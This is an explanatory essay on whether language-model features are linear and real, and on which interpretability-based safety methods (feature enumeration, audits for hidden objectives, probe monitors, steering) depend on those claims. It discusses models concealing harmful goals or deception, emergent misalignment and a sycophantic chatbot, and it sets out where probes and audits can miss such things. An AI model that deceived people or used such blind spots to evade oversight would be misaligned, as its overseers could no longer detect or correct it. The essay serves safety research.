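# Are Features Real and Linear? How the Answer Shapes What Interpretability Can Do for AI Safety

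## What does it mean to say that a model's features are real and linear?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical weights. A training procedure adjusts those weights automatically, so nobody writes down the rules the network follows, and they are hard to read from the weights. Interpretability research tries to work out what a trained network computes by examining its internal states. This matters for AI safety because a model could behave well in every test its developers run and still pursue a goal they did not intend. Evidence from inside the model might reveal such a goal when the model's behaviour does not.

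Most current interpretability work assumes that a network has features, roughly the properties and variables it tracks, such as "this text is in French", and that it stores each feature as a direction in a space of numbers. Researchers dispute both assumptions, and a fair part of the dispute comes from using the same words for different claims.

### Activation vectors, directions and superposition

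A language model splits its input into small pieces of text, called tokens, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. The list might have 512 entries in a small model and has thousands in a large one. An activation vector is a point in a space with one dimension per entry, and a direction is a fixed vector in that space. The dot product v·x measures how far an activation vector x extends along a direction v. It is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries.

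The classic example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that a language model assigns to single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen", so the difference between "woman" and "man" acts as a gender direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) generalised from such findings to what it called the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a network represents features of its input as directions, and when several features are present, the activation vector is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. The phrase is older, and a 1976 cognitive science paper used it for the idea that people arrange numbers along a mental line. But *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues,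 2026) counted only five papers containing it up to the end of 2022, and 612 by December 2025.

"Linear" describes only the step from features to activation vector. Whether a text is sarcastic is a highly nonlinear function of its words, but the hypothesis is that the network stores the answer along a direction in activation space once it has computed it. One reason to expect this is that each neuron in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum of the activation vector, so it can pick out anything stored along a direction in a single step.

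Linear probes and steering are two standard tools that rely on directions. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activation vectors with known labels. For example, they might collect a model's activation vectors for a thousand true and a thousand false sentences, then fit a direction w and an offset b so that w·x + b is positive when the vector x comes from a true sentence and negative otherwise. To steer a model, researchers add a multiple of a direction to its activation vector while it runs and observe how the output changes. In the best-known case, as Lee and colleagues recount, strengthening a "Golden Gate Bridge" direction in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet pushed its answers towards the bridge.

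Probes and interventions support different conclusions. Lee and colleagues distinguish forming a representation from using it. A successful probe shows that a property can be read from the activations at some layer, but the rest of the network might not use it. An intervention such as steering tests whether the property affects later computation.

Individual neurons, the separate entries of the vector, would be the most convenient units. Some neurons have a clear meaning, but many are polysemantic, responding to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

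Elhage and colleagues proposed an explanation called superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them slightly overlapping directions. They demonstrated it in a tiny network that had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. The recovery step ends in a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. When all five features were always active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs with opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

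Superposition in the pentagon causes interference, meaning that one active feature produces a false reading for another. Neighbouring directions lie 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is active at strength 1, reading along a neighbouring direction gives cos 72°, or about 0.31, even though the neighbouring feature is absent. The network can remove most of this interference by subtracting a small constant before the ReLU, provided features are rarely active together. With five independent features, each active on 10% of inputs, two or more are active together on only about 8% of inputs.

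A space of n dimensions can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish storing features linearly from being able to read them out linearly. If the decoder can be nonlinear, classical results on compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, imply that m features fit into about k·log(m/k) dimensions when at most k are active together. For a million features with a hundred active at a time, this is roughly 900 dimensions, up to a constant factor.

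*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* argues that polysemantic neurons alone do not prove superposition, which requires both that features be directions and that there be more of them than dimensions. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample in which a network has one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next word. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction error (cross-entropy loss) is about 0.8. If it fires for two unrelated features, the error falls to about 0.7. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even though the network has no superposition.

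### How a sparse autoencoder works

If networks do use superposition, researchers need a way to find the overlapping directions without knowing in advance what they stand for. The usual method is the sparse autoencoder, a second, small network that learns to rebuild activation vectors from a few entries of a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry is called a latent and has its own fixed direction. The decomposition is

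$$x = \sum_j a_j f_j + \text{error}$$

where x is the activation vector, $f_j$ is the direction of latent j, and $a_j$ is the strength with which that latent is active on this input. (In practice there is also a constant offset, left out here.)

In a made-up example, activation vectors have three entries and the dictionary has four latents, with directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8, 0). When the model reads a French lease, its activation vector is x = (2.2, 0.1, 3.2).

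1. The encoder scores each latent. Let it take the dot product of x with the latent's direction and subtract 0.2. The scores are 2.0, −0.1, 3.0 and −1.6.
2. A ReLU sets the negative scores to zero, so the strengths are 2, 0, 3 and 0. Two latents out of four are active.
3. The decoder multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results: 2·(1, 0, 0) + 3·(0, 0, 1) = (2, 0, 3).
4. The error is whatever remains: (0.2, 0.1, 0.2).

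Training adjusts the encoder and the directions together to minimize the squared error, here 0.09, plus a penalty of λ times the sum of the strengths, here 5λ. The penalty makes the dictionary sparse. Switching off the first latent would reduce the penalty by 2λ but raise the squared error to 4.89, so keeping it on gives a lower total for this input only if λ is below 2.4.

The procedure doesn't use meaning, so somebody has to label the latents afterwards. They look through the texts that activate the first latent most strongly, notice that they are all French, and write "French" next to it. In the real experiment, Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a 512-neuron layer of a one-layer language model, building dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. They judged the typical latent much easier to interpret than the typical neuron. They also looked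 for a simple number that would measure whether an autoencoder was working, but reported finding none that was satisfactory. A low training loss means that the dictionary can rebuild the activations accurately from a few latents at a time, but it doesn't establish whether those latents match anything the model itself computes with.

### What counts as a feature

Researchers do not agree on what a feature is. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and were not fully satisfied with any of them. Calling every function of the input a feature is too broad, because "cat plus car" would then count as much as "cat". Restricting the word to properties that humans understand is too narrow, since a protein-folding system might track some chemical structure that nobody has yet named. They settled for defining a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate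 a neuron, which they admitted is slightly circular.

Others use "feature" to mean a computational intermediate, which is any value the network computes between input and output and then uses, whether or not it corresponds to something in the world. This sense comes from comparing networks to ordinary software, where one would want to recover a program's variables.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) also observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use "feature" both for the thing inside the network and for what it stands for. Philosophers call these the vehicle and the content of a representation. With the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the direction is the vehicle and the bridge is the content. Whether features are linear is a question about the vehicles, not about which contents the model represents.

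Papers from 2026 still use "feature" in different ways. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reserves the word for a unit of a sparse autoencoder and treats the relation between such units and human concepts as something to investigate. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions and circuit components as things researchers have called features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses a deliberately neutral definition, in which a feature is a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and causally affects its expression. It warns that any such structure may be only one of several for the same concept. Calling the autoencoder unit a "latent" and keeping "feature" for whatever the model is supposed to represent is safer, because that leaves open whether the two match.

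Whether a network looks linear can depend on how its features are defined. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on games of Othello. Probes for whether a square holds a black or a white stone do rather badly, which looks like evidence against linearity. But probes for whether the stone is "mine" or "yours" (from the point of view of the player about to move) are almost perfect.

### Four claims that people run together

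With those terms in place, the statement that a model's features are real and linear comes apart into four claims:

- The weak linear representation hypothesis: the network represents some or many of its features as directions.
- The strong linear representation hypothesis: it represents all of them, or nearly all, as directions.
- Monosemanticity: each of the things it represents has one meaning, which a person can state without describing the rest of the network.
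- Realism: there is a single correct list of the network's features, and a good enough tool would converge on it.

Lewis Smith, a researcher on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, distinguished the weak and strong forms in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). He considered the weak form well supported and the strong form probably false, mainly because a system can act on knowledge without having a separate internal variable for it. He also argued that researchers working on sparse autoencoders assume monosemanticity as an extra premise without saying so, for instance when they rate a latent by whether its top-activating texts have something obvious in common.

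A network that stores sentiment along a line and the days of the week around a circle satisfies the weak form but, on the usual reading, violates the strong one. That reading is open to dispute. Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, said in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the paper's definition had mixed up two ideas. One is that features are one-dimensional. The other is that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense, so that combining features means adding vectors and a more intense feature has a longer vector. Olah cares about the second idea, and a circular feature can satisfy it.

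The strict "all" form is also easier to refute, because one clear counterexample is enough. Hardly anything could refute the "some" form, since its defender can always reply that the counterexample was not one of the features they meant. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim of linearity to name a model, a layer, a feature and a dataset. The claim then fails if no linear probe reaches a stated accuracy in that setting.

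A feature can be linear without having an obvious meaning. Smith gives the example of a loop counter, where a network repeats an internal procedure several times and keeps the count along one direction. Researchers could change the computation by steering along that direction. But someone who sorted texts by how strongly they activate it might find no common theme, because the count is not a property of the text. Only a person who already understood the procedure would recognise it. Some meaningful features are also nonlinear. One counterexample in the survey by Lee and colleagues is a GRU, an older type of network, that encodes a token's position in a sequence in concentric shells. A position such as "third in the sequence" has a clear meaning but no direction of its own.

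Realism needs separate treatment because two different lists of meaningful directions can describe a model's activations equally well. Smith imagines a model that represents coloured shapes, with three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six latents, one for each colour and shape ("red", "square" and so on), describes its activations completely. So does a dictionary of nine, one for each combination ("red square", "blue circle" and so on). Every latent in both is a direction with an obvious meaning. The sparsity penalty favours the nine-entry dictionary, although most people would call the six-entry one the true list. If the colour and shape directions have length 1 and are at right angles, representing a red square takes two units of strength in the six-entry dictionary, one for each latent, but only √2 (about 1.41) in the nine-entry dictionary, which uses a single latent pointing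 between the two directions.

Realism can also hold where the other claims fail. If an engineer translated a known program into network weights, the program's variables, such as loop counters, would be the correct list of features even if the network stored some of them along curves. The tiny networks of 2022 are a similar but easier case. Elhage and colleagues could call superposition the "ground truth" there because they had put the features in themselves, but nobody has such a list of features for a language model.

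Smith thinks the strong hypothesis leans towards realism. In the discussion under his essay, he wrote that its stronger versions seem to predict a set of true features on which a wide enough autoencoder should converge. Whether they do depends on what "the features used by the network" means. If the phrase only describes how features are stored, the strong hypothesis fits the six-entry and nine-entry dictionaries equally well. If "used" means "read by later layers", those layers could show which dictionary is right. For example, a network that always reads colour separately from shape uses the six features. But a network might read colour in one place and "red square" in another, in which case this test wouldn't produce a single list either.

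Bricken and colleagues declined to say whether models are composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact, but finding similar latents in different models made them lean towards the first view. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one true decomposition. Biologists describe the same animal in terms of organs, cells or molecules depending on what they want to explain, and on this view researchers should judge a feature list by how well it supports prediction and intervention. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) states that the features found by sparse autoencoders, a current tool, are not a unique decomposition of a model's activity.

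The strong hypothesis and monosemanticity together imply that a large enough catalogue of features would describe the model's whole computation in terms a person could check. Enumerative safety, the proposal to list a model's features and inspect each one, needs a catalogue close to this. Finding a single worrying representation requires only the weak hypothesis.

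## Which safety uses of model internals need which of these claims?

Some safety uses of model internals depend on the four claims, while others hardly do. Someone who stopped believing the strong linear representation hypothesis would have to drop the plan of certifying a model by listing its features. They could still use a probe to flag lies in a deployed model, since this only requires one property to be readable from the activations.

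Five common uses need quite different things:

| Use | Claims it needs | What fails if they are false | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing and checking all features | Strong linearity (or some other known format that covers everything), monosemanticity, and either realism or a proof that every complete list gives the same verdict | The step from "nothing bad on the list" to "nothing bad in the model" | A partial catalogue that helps auditors decide where to look |
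| Auditing for a hidden objective | To find one: weak linearity for that objective, and a meaning that a person can recognise. To rule one out: the further claim that any such objective would show up in this form | Clean results lose most of their weight | Positive findings, and tests of behaviour |
| Monitoring with a probe | Only that a linear classifier can read the chosen property | The probe misses cases | Nonlinear classifiers and detectors of unusual activations |
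| Steering | Weak linearity for the target behaviour, with a causal effect | The edit does nothing, or does something else | Prompting and further training |
| Studying how misalignment arises | Weak linearity for whatever researchers track; realism if the explanation depends on one particular list of features | Histories of training told as the arrival of features | Measures that involve no features, and experiments on training data |

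### Listing and checking every feature

Elhage and colleagues made the first proposal in their 2022 paper on toy networks. They wanted grounds for confidence that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate people, and thought "the ability to identify and enumerate over all features" would be a promising tool. The approach "came to be known as *enumerative safety*" (*Securing the Future of GenAI*, 2024).

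*Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) explains why a complete set of features could matter for safety. Machine learning usually deals in average performance over some distribution of inputs, but "this model will never lie" is a claim about every input, and researchers can't test them all. A complete set of features might give researchers "a hook to enumerate over", and so a way to make claims about all of the model's behaviour. Olah called the idea vague and highly speculative, and thought it would require solving both superposition and the problem of scaling the analysis to large models.

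Superposition rules out the simple ways of making the list. In a network without it, researchers could find one meaningful direction, remove it from the activations and search what remained for the next one. When directions overlap, removing one damages the others. In the pentagon network, removing one of the five directions flattens the other four onto a single line.

Even a complete list of features wouldn't be enough, because a model has to represent deception to follow a detective story, so finding a deception feature proves little. Elhage and colleagues therefore had in mind checking that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits (groups of connected components that together carry out a computation). *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which reports features from Claude 3 Sonnet, similarly cautions that although many of them are plausibly useful for safety, it has not shown that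 any are *actually* useful. It adds that a satisfactory analysis would probably have to cover their circuits too.

The plan needs the strong hypothesis because an inspector cannot check what the list leaves out. If a model keeps a few per cent of its variables in a format that the tool can't search, the list will omit them and the inspector won't be able to tell from it that anything is missing. The format need not be linear. The list could include a circle of weekdays if the tool could search for circles. Smith's case is harder for enumeration to handle, because the model acts on some piece of knowledge but has no separate variable for it.

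Monosemanticity matters at the next step, when somebody reads the entries. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a hypothetical safety team that picks the 1,000 autoencoder latents that look most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds that none of them causes deception, and declares the model safer. The team would never examine latents with harmless-looking descriptions, which could still contribute to deception. Checking every latent would remove this selection problem, but a reviewer could still pass a harmful latent by misunderstanding what it does. There may also be an enormous number to check. Olah hopes that features come in families, such as "token X in language Y", which people could inspect together. He accepts that AI systems may have to do part of the work, which raises the question of whether to trust them.

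Realism is a less obvious requirement. Two complete lists of features can divide up the same model differently, as with the coloured shapes. "The user is an inspector" and "hide the error" might each look innocent on a list of simple properties, but a list of combinations would have one alarming entry for both. Two teams with different lists could then reach different verdicts on the same model.

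*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives conditions under which one list is special. It scores a dictionary on its size and on the most entries it needs to describe any single input. If features occur in a rich enough range of combinations, then, under a restriction on size, any efficient rival to the original dictionary must sometimes use at least twice as many entries. The restriction matters because, in the case of the coloured shapes, the six-entry dictionary needs two entries per object and the nine-entry dictionary needs only one. Neither wins on both scores, so only a preference for small dictionaries picks out the six-entry one. Enumerative safety would not need realism if every complete list led to the same verdict, but somebody would have to prove this.

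A guarantee might also come from renormalisation, a framework physicists use to describe a system at a coarse scale and work out which fine details they can ignore. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) borrow from it in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*. The goal would be a coarse description of a neural network's features, with a bound on how much the discarded detail could affect behaviour. Greenspan and colleagues do not expect the network to have a single canonical coarse description, so this approach wouldn't depend on realism. It is still a research agenda, and they acknowledge that it may produce diagnostics rather than guarantees.

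### Finding one thing and ruling everything out

Smith argued that how much the strong hypothesis matters depends on whether researchers want existence proofs or exhaustive guarantees. An existence proof shows that a model contains a particular worrying representation, so one good example is enough, no matter how much of the model remains unexplained. An exhaustive guarantee shows that the model contains no such representation, so every unexplained part weakens the guarantee.

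Auditors looking for a hidden objective can learn something important from a single latent. They receive a model that behaves well and ask whether training has given it a goal that its developers didn't intend. Suppose they find a latent that becomes active whenever the model works out what its graders would reward. Suppose also that switching it off changes the model's answers. This finding requires only that the weak hypothesis holds for this one representation and that the auditors can recognise what it means. The finding would matter just as much if a larger dictionary divided the latent in two, or if the model stored dates on a spiral.

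If they find nothing, they need the further premise that a model with a hidden objective would have stored it, or something that reliably goes with it, in a form their search covers. This premise is narrower than the strong hypothesis because it concerns only objectives. It isn't clearly safer to assume, because Smith suspects that a system might have goals without any internal variable for them.

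Auditors also usually search a substitute for the model, such as a sparse autoencoder, and two networks can produce the same outputs by different procedures. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that a mechanism could therefore be absent from the substitute but present in the original, and recommends reporting the scope of each search. Auditors can support the claim "we found no deception circuit among the components in the top 10% by attribution score" (a measure of how much a component contributes to the output), but they usually can't support the claim "there is no deception circuit".

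### How much a clean search is worth

An illustrative calculation, with made-up numbers, shows how much depends on these premises. Suppose that the prior probability of a hidden harmful goal is 10%. Auditors search the model's features, and for now assume that the search never raises a false alarm. Call the detection rate d: the probability that the search finds a harmful goal if the model has one. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a harmful goal after a clean result is

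$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{0.1\,(1-d)}{0.1\,(1-d) + 0.9}$$

Of 1,000 such models, 100 have a harmful goal. A search with a 95% detection rate misses 5 of them, so 5 of the 905 models that pass are dangerous, or about 0.6%. A search with a 50% detection rate misses 50, so 50 of the 950 that pass are dangerous, or about 5.3%.

An alarm, by contrast, proves that the model has a harmful goal, because the example allows no false alarms. This is true at either detection rate, though a search with the lower rate finds fewer harmful goals.

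Doubts about features affect the detection rate, d. For the search to succeed, the model has to store the goal along a direction (linearity), the dictionary has to contain a latent for that direction (completeness), and a reviewer has to recognise what the latent stands for (naming). The detection rate is the product of the probabilities of these three steps, each conditional on the earlier ones succeeding. If each probability is 80%, d is only 51%. For d to reach 95%, each has to be about 98%. If auditors examined only 30% of the computation and the goal were equally likely to be anywhere in it, d could not exceed 30%, and a clean result would leave the probability of such a goal at 7.2% or more.

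Suppose someone gives the strong hypothesis even odds of being true, and expects the search to catch 95% of harmful goals if it is true and 50% if it is false. Their expected detection rate is the average, 72.5%, which leaves about a 3% probability of a harmful goal after a clean result. Settling the dispute would change that to 0.6% if the hypothesis is true or 5.3% if it is false. Whether the hypothesis is a crux depends on the decision they face. It is a crux for a developer who releases models only when the probability is below 1%, because they would release in the first case and hold back in the second. It isn't a crux for a developer whose limit is 6%, who would release either way.

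Repeating the search helps only if the second attempt fails for different reasons. Two independent searches that each catch half of all harmful goals would catch 75% between them, and a second clean result would lower the probability of a harmful goal from 5.3% to 2.7%. But if both searches miss a goal because the model doesn't store it as a direction, the second clean result leaves the probability at 5.3%. This is a good reason to combine a feature search with tests of behaviour, which may fail in other ways.

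Assuming no false alarms is optimistic. Suppose the search also raises an alarm for 10% of the models without a harmful goal, perhaps because a latent labelled as a plan to deceive actually represents deception in fiction. At a detection rate of 50%, a model that sets off the alarm then has a 36% chance of having a harmful goal (0.05/0.14). So existence proofs also need some check for mislabelling. Auditors can follow up an alarm, for instance by changing the latent and watching what the model does, and they only have to do this for the latents that set off the alarm.

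### Monitoring, steering and the study of training

Monitoring with a probe needs even less than the weak hypothesis. Researchers choose the property beforehand, so nobody has to interpret a dictionary. The property only has to be linearly readable from the model's activations during use. Olah describes how a property can be readable this way without a corresponding feature. One layer of an image network might have detectors for dog snouts, fur and eyes, while only a later layer has a detector for dog heads. A probe will still find a "dog head" direction in the earlier layer, because the parts predict the head well.

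Olah warns people who use probes to discover features about this. For a monitor it's mostly helpful, although a probe that relies on snouts and eyes may miss a dog photographed from behind. A lie detector could fail in the same way if its training examples all shared some incidental property. If no linear probe works, a nonlinear classifier might. Another option in *Understanding AI from the Inside* is to record activations during normal behaviour and flag outliers, which requires no claim about features. A probe for a known property can't cover dangers that nobody thought to label, and Elhage and colleagues were drawn to enumeration partly because of these "unknown unknowns".

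Steering also requires that changing the activations along a direction changes the model's behavior. For example, a medical chatbot might tell a patient who has fainted to go to hospital, then back down when the patient blames stress. To correct this, researchers write pairs of inputs in which a speaker stands by an assessment in the first and gives way in the second. They record the activation vector at the last token of each input in a chosen layer, subtract the second vector from the first, and average the differences over the pairs. Adding this average to the chatbot's activations as it writes should make it stand by its advice.

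Steering a model along a direction requires that the direction affect the behaviour, but it needn't be the model's only representation of the concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of refusal, which researchers can steer along a single direction even if the model also encodes it in other ways. Steering can fail without producing an error, since a vector that works on one set of examples may have little effect on a related task. A developer who claims to have removed a behaviour altogether needs a guarantee that covers every pathway to it, because the model might have another pathway or develop one later.

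Researchers studying how misalignment arises use internal evidence to explain and prevent it rather than to certify a finished model. They compare checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training, to find out when an unwanted behaviour forms and what causes it. The weak hypothesis is enough to follow one direction from checkpoint to checkpoint. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reviews work in which features associated with emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour that follows from narrow training on bad examples) sometimes gave a warning before behavioural tests did. Other methods don't need features. The local learning coefficient, a measure of a model's effective complexity, can reveal a transition during training without any account of what the model represents. Researchers can also filter the training data, train again and compare the results.

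Realism matters more for this work than for probes or steering. "The model became deceptive when it acquired feature X" may stop being a good explanation if another, equally accurate dictionary has no X. Researchers have already revised explanations of small networks in this way. One team explained how networks learn group operations (rules for combining things such as rotations) using representation theory, a branch of algebra. A second team argued that this account was incomplete and proposed another, based on subsets called cosets. A third showed that both were incomplete and gave a broader account that covered them. Causal findings about training are less exposed to such revisions. If leaving out certain documents prevents deceptive behaviour from forming, developers can use that result even while researchers disagree about which features the documents would have produced.

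## How strong is the evidence that concepts are stored as directions?

Othello-GPT is an eight-layer network that predicts legal next moves in the game Othello. It was trained only on lists of moves, which don't show the board. Othello is a convenient test of the linear representation hypothesis because researchers know what is on every square after every move and can check a probe's output against it.

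*Emergent World Representations* (2022) reported that nonlinear probes could recover the state of the board from the network's activations, while linear probes did poorly. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg probed the same network for whether each square was "mine", "yours" or empty, instead of black, white or empty. Always guessing the most likely state of a square is right 61.8% of the time.

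| Probe | Accuracy at the first layer | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

A linear probe for colour can fail even when the network stores, along directions, everything needed to work out the colour. Let s be 1 if a piece belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The piece is black when s·t = 1 and white when s·t = −1. Suppose the network stores s and t along two directions. A linear probe for colour then has a score of the form a·s + b·t + c. The score must be positive in both cases where the piece is black, (s, t) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and negative in both cases where it is white, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). But the two scores in each pair add up to 2c, so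 2c would have to be both positive and negative, which is impossible.

Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network uses these directions. In 1,000 positions, they changed the owner of a piece by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations at each layer, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about as few as with an earlier, more complicated nonlinear method (0.12). A separate study, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), found almost the same probe accuracies.

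The board doesn't explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, the network often gets all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the one where a probe can read the whole board, so it may use a shortcut for crowded positions. Still, this is about as good as evidence for linearity gets. The editing experiment independently supported the new definition of the feature, which would normally look like an excuse because it was adopted after a probe had failed. Researchers also had the correct answer for every square, which they don't have for a concept like honesty.

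### Truth, sentiment and refusal

Language models are a harder case, and early results depended heavily on the test data. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a set of word embeddings from 2014, scored 75% on king-and-queen analogies but below 30% on a larger and more varied set.

Since then, researchers have reported directions for more abstract concepts. Marks and Tegmark found in 2023 that a simple linear probe could separate true statements from false ones across a range of topics and datasets, according to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026). Later work listed by Lee and colleagues found linear representations of truthfulness and honesty in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Researchers also found a sentiment direction in three small models reading film reviews, where both probing and steering worked best in the middle layers and less well towards the end. A 2025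 comparison covering truthfulness, refusal, sycophancy and three other behaviours also found the best performance near the middle, at layer 15 of a 28-layer model.

The evidence for a refusal direction comes from two different experiments. Arditi and colleagues took the difference between a model's average activations on two sets of prompts. In one experiment they added this vector to the activations at its full length, and in the other they removed the component of the activations along it. Both edits worked, but Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the edits support different claims. Doubling the vector's length would double the change made by adding it, but would make no difference to the removal. The addition experiment is therefore evidence about a displacement of a certain size, while the removal experiment is evidence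 only about a line through the activation space.

A long list of successes can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Among the papers surveyed by Lee and colleagues, more assume linearity to justify a method than test it. The tests mostly used concepts that researchers had reason to expect to be linear.

### Three versions and a proof about the final layer

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, separated three things that people mean by a linear representation:

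- Shared subspace: the differences between "king" and "queen", "man" and "woman" and all similar pairs lie along one line.
- Measurement: a linear probe can read the concept.
- Intervention: adding a vector changes the concept without changing others.

They showed how the three are related in the last step of a language model. The model turns the input text x into a final activation vector λ(x) and has another vector γ(y) for each possible next word y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)), so

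$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen}\mid x)}{P(\text{king}\mid x)} = \lambda(x)\cdot\big(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})\big)$$

If the word differences for gender all point the same way, the right-hand side is a linear reading of λ(x) along that direction. A shared subspace therefore implies measurement. Intervention requires a vector with a positive dot product with the gender direction and a zero dot product with the direction of every concept that can vary independently of gender, such as language or capitalisation. Adding this vector to λ(x) makes "queen" more likely relative to "king" but doesn't change the relative probability of "king" and "King".

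Park and colleagues tested this on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, using 27 concepts, most of them grammatical or lexical (plurals, verb endings, capitals of countries). For 26 of the concepts, word pairs lined up with a common direction much better than random pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. In one steering example, the model initially continued "Long live the" with "king". As they increased the strength of the gender vector, "queen" became the most likely continuation, and "king" eventually dropped out of the top five.

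A complication in the proof is that training doesn't determine which angles between concept directions are meaningful. The same model can be written in different coordinates by transforming the γ vectors and making a compensating change to the λ vectors. This keeps every output probability the same but can change the angles. For example, two concept directions at right angles, (1, 0) and (0, 1), could become (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. Park and colleagues proposed measuring angles in a way that puts independent concepts at right angles, and found that most pairs of their 27 concepts were close to perpendicular when measured this way.

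This last result is weaker than it looks. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the same near-right angles appear almost everywhere, including where they should not. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are already nearly perpendicular, and Lee and colleagues add that the kind of rescaling Park and colleagues use can make random vectors nearly perpendicular without any independence between concepts. This objection does not affect the word-pair and steering results.

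Superposition also limits the intervention version. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) points out that when concepts outnumber dimensions, their directions can't all be perpendicular, so steering some concepts also affects others. These side effects may be small.

The larger gap is that the theory concerns a model's final layer, while experiments find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. The derivation works because a model's last step is a dot product followed by a fixed formula, and Park and colleagues state that they don't address intermediate layers. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) proposes that linear structure appears because the usual training objective encourages it, but this too concerns the final layer. Several of the nonlinear representations in the survey by Lee and colleagues,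 such as spirals for numbers, come from the final layer. Lee and colleagues call the mismatch an open problem. Until it is solved, only experiments support the case for directions in middle layers, where most safety work is done.

### Turning the slogan into a testable claim

Lee and colleagues turn their demand for a named model, layer, feature and dataset into a formal definition. It treats the dataset as a distribution D of inputs and adds a way of scoring errors ℓ and a tolerance ε. If h(x) is the activation vector for input x and y(x) is the true value of the feature, the network linearly represents the feature in that setting when some matrix W and offset b satisfy

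$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,\big[\ell\big(W h(x)+b,\; y(x)\big)\big]\le \varepsilon$$

Suppose we count a concept as stored in directions if a linear probe can read it with an error rate of at most 2%. On games of random legal moves, Othello-GPT meets this standard for "mine, yours or empty" from the fourth layer on, where the probe's accuracy is at least 98.3%, but not at the third layer, where it is 97.2%. It doesn't meet the standard for "black, white or empty" at any layer, because the error rate is always at least 25%. These results may not hold for games between skilled players.

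The inequality covers whether a model forms a representation, but not whether the model uses it. To test use, researchers have to specify an edit to h(x) and check that the output changes as expected for the altered feature. Othello-GPT also passes this test.

Probes can overstate or understate what a network represents. A flexible probe may learn the task from its training labels instead of reading out an answer the network already computed, which is one reason to prefer linear probes and to test them on an untrained network as well. Linear probes on an untrained Othello-GPT were only 34% to 37% accurate. But a linear probe may miss information stored in another format. Lee and colleagues cite work in which a nonlinear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences in several languages more accurately than comparable linear probes.

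### Storing a feature linearly and reading it linearly

A feature can be hard for a linear probe to read even if the network stores it along a direction. Garg and colleagues assign each feature two vectors. The network adds the first, the representation vector, to its activations when the feature is present. The second, the probe vector, reads the feature's strength through a dot product with the activations.

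A concept's probe vector and its representation vector can differ. Suppose the representation vector for "cat" is (1, 0) and the one for "happy" is (1, 1). A text about a happy cat then has the activation vector (2, 1). The probe vectors (1, −1) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "happy" each give a reading of 1. Happiness doesn't affect the cat reading because the cat probe's dot product with (1, 1) is zero, but the probe points 45 degrees away from the direction that stores "cat". Adding the cat probe to the activation to steer the model would raise the reading for "cat" by 2 and lower the reading for "happy" by 1. Yao and colleagues make the same point in general terms. Probes and steering vectors are both lists of d numbers, but they change differently when the coordinates change, so evidence about one doesn't automatically transfer to the other.

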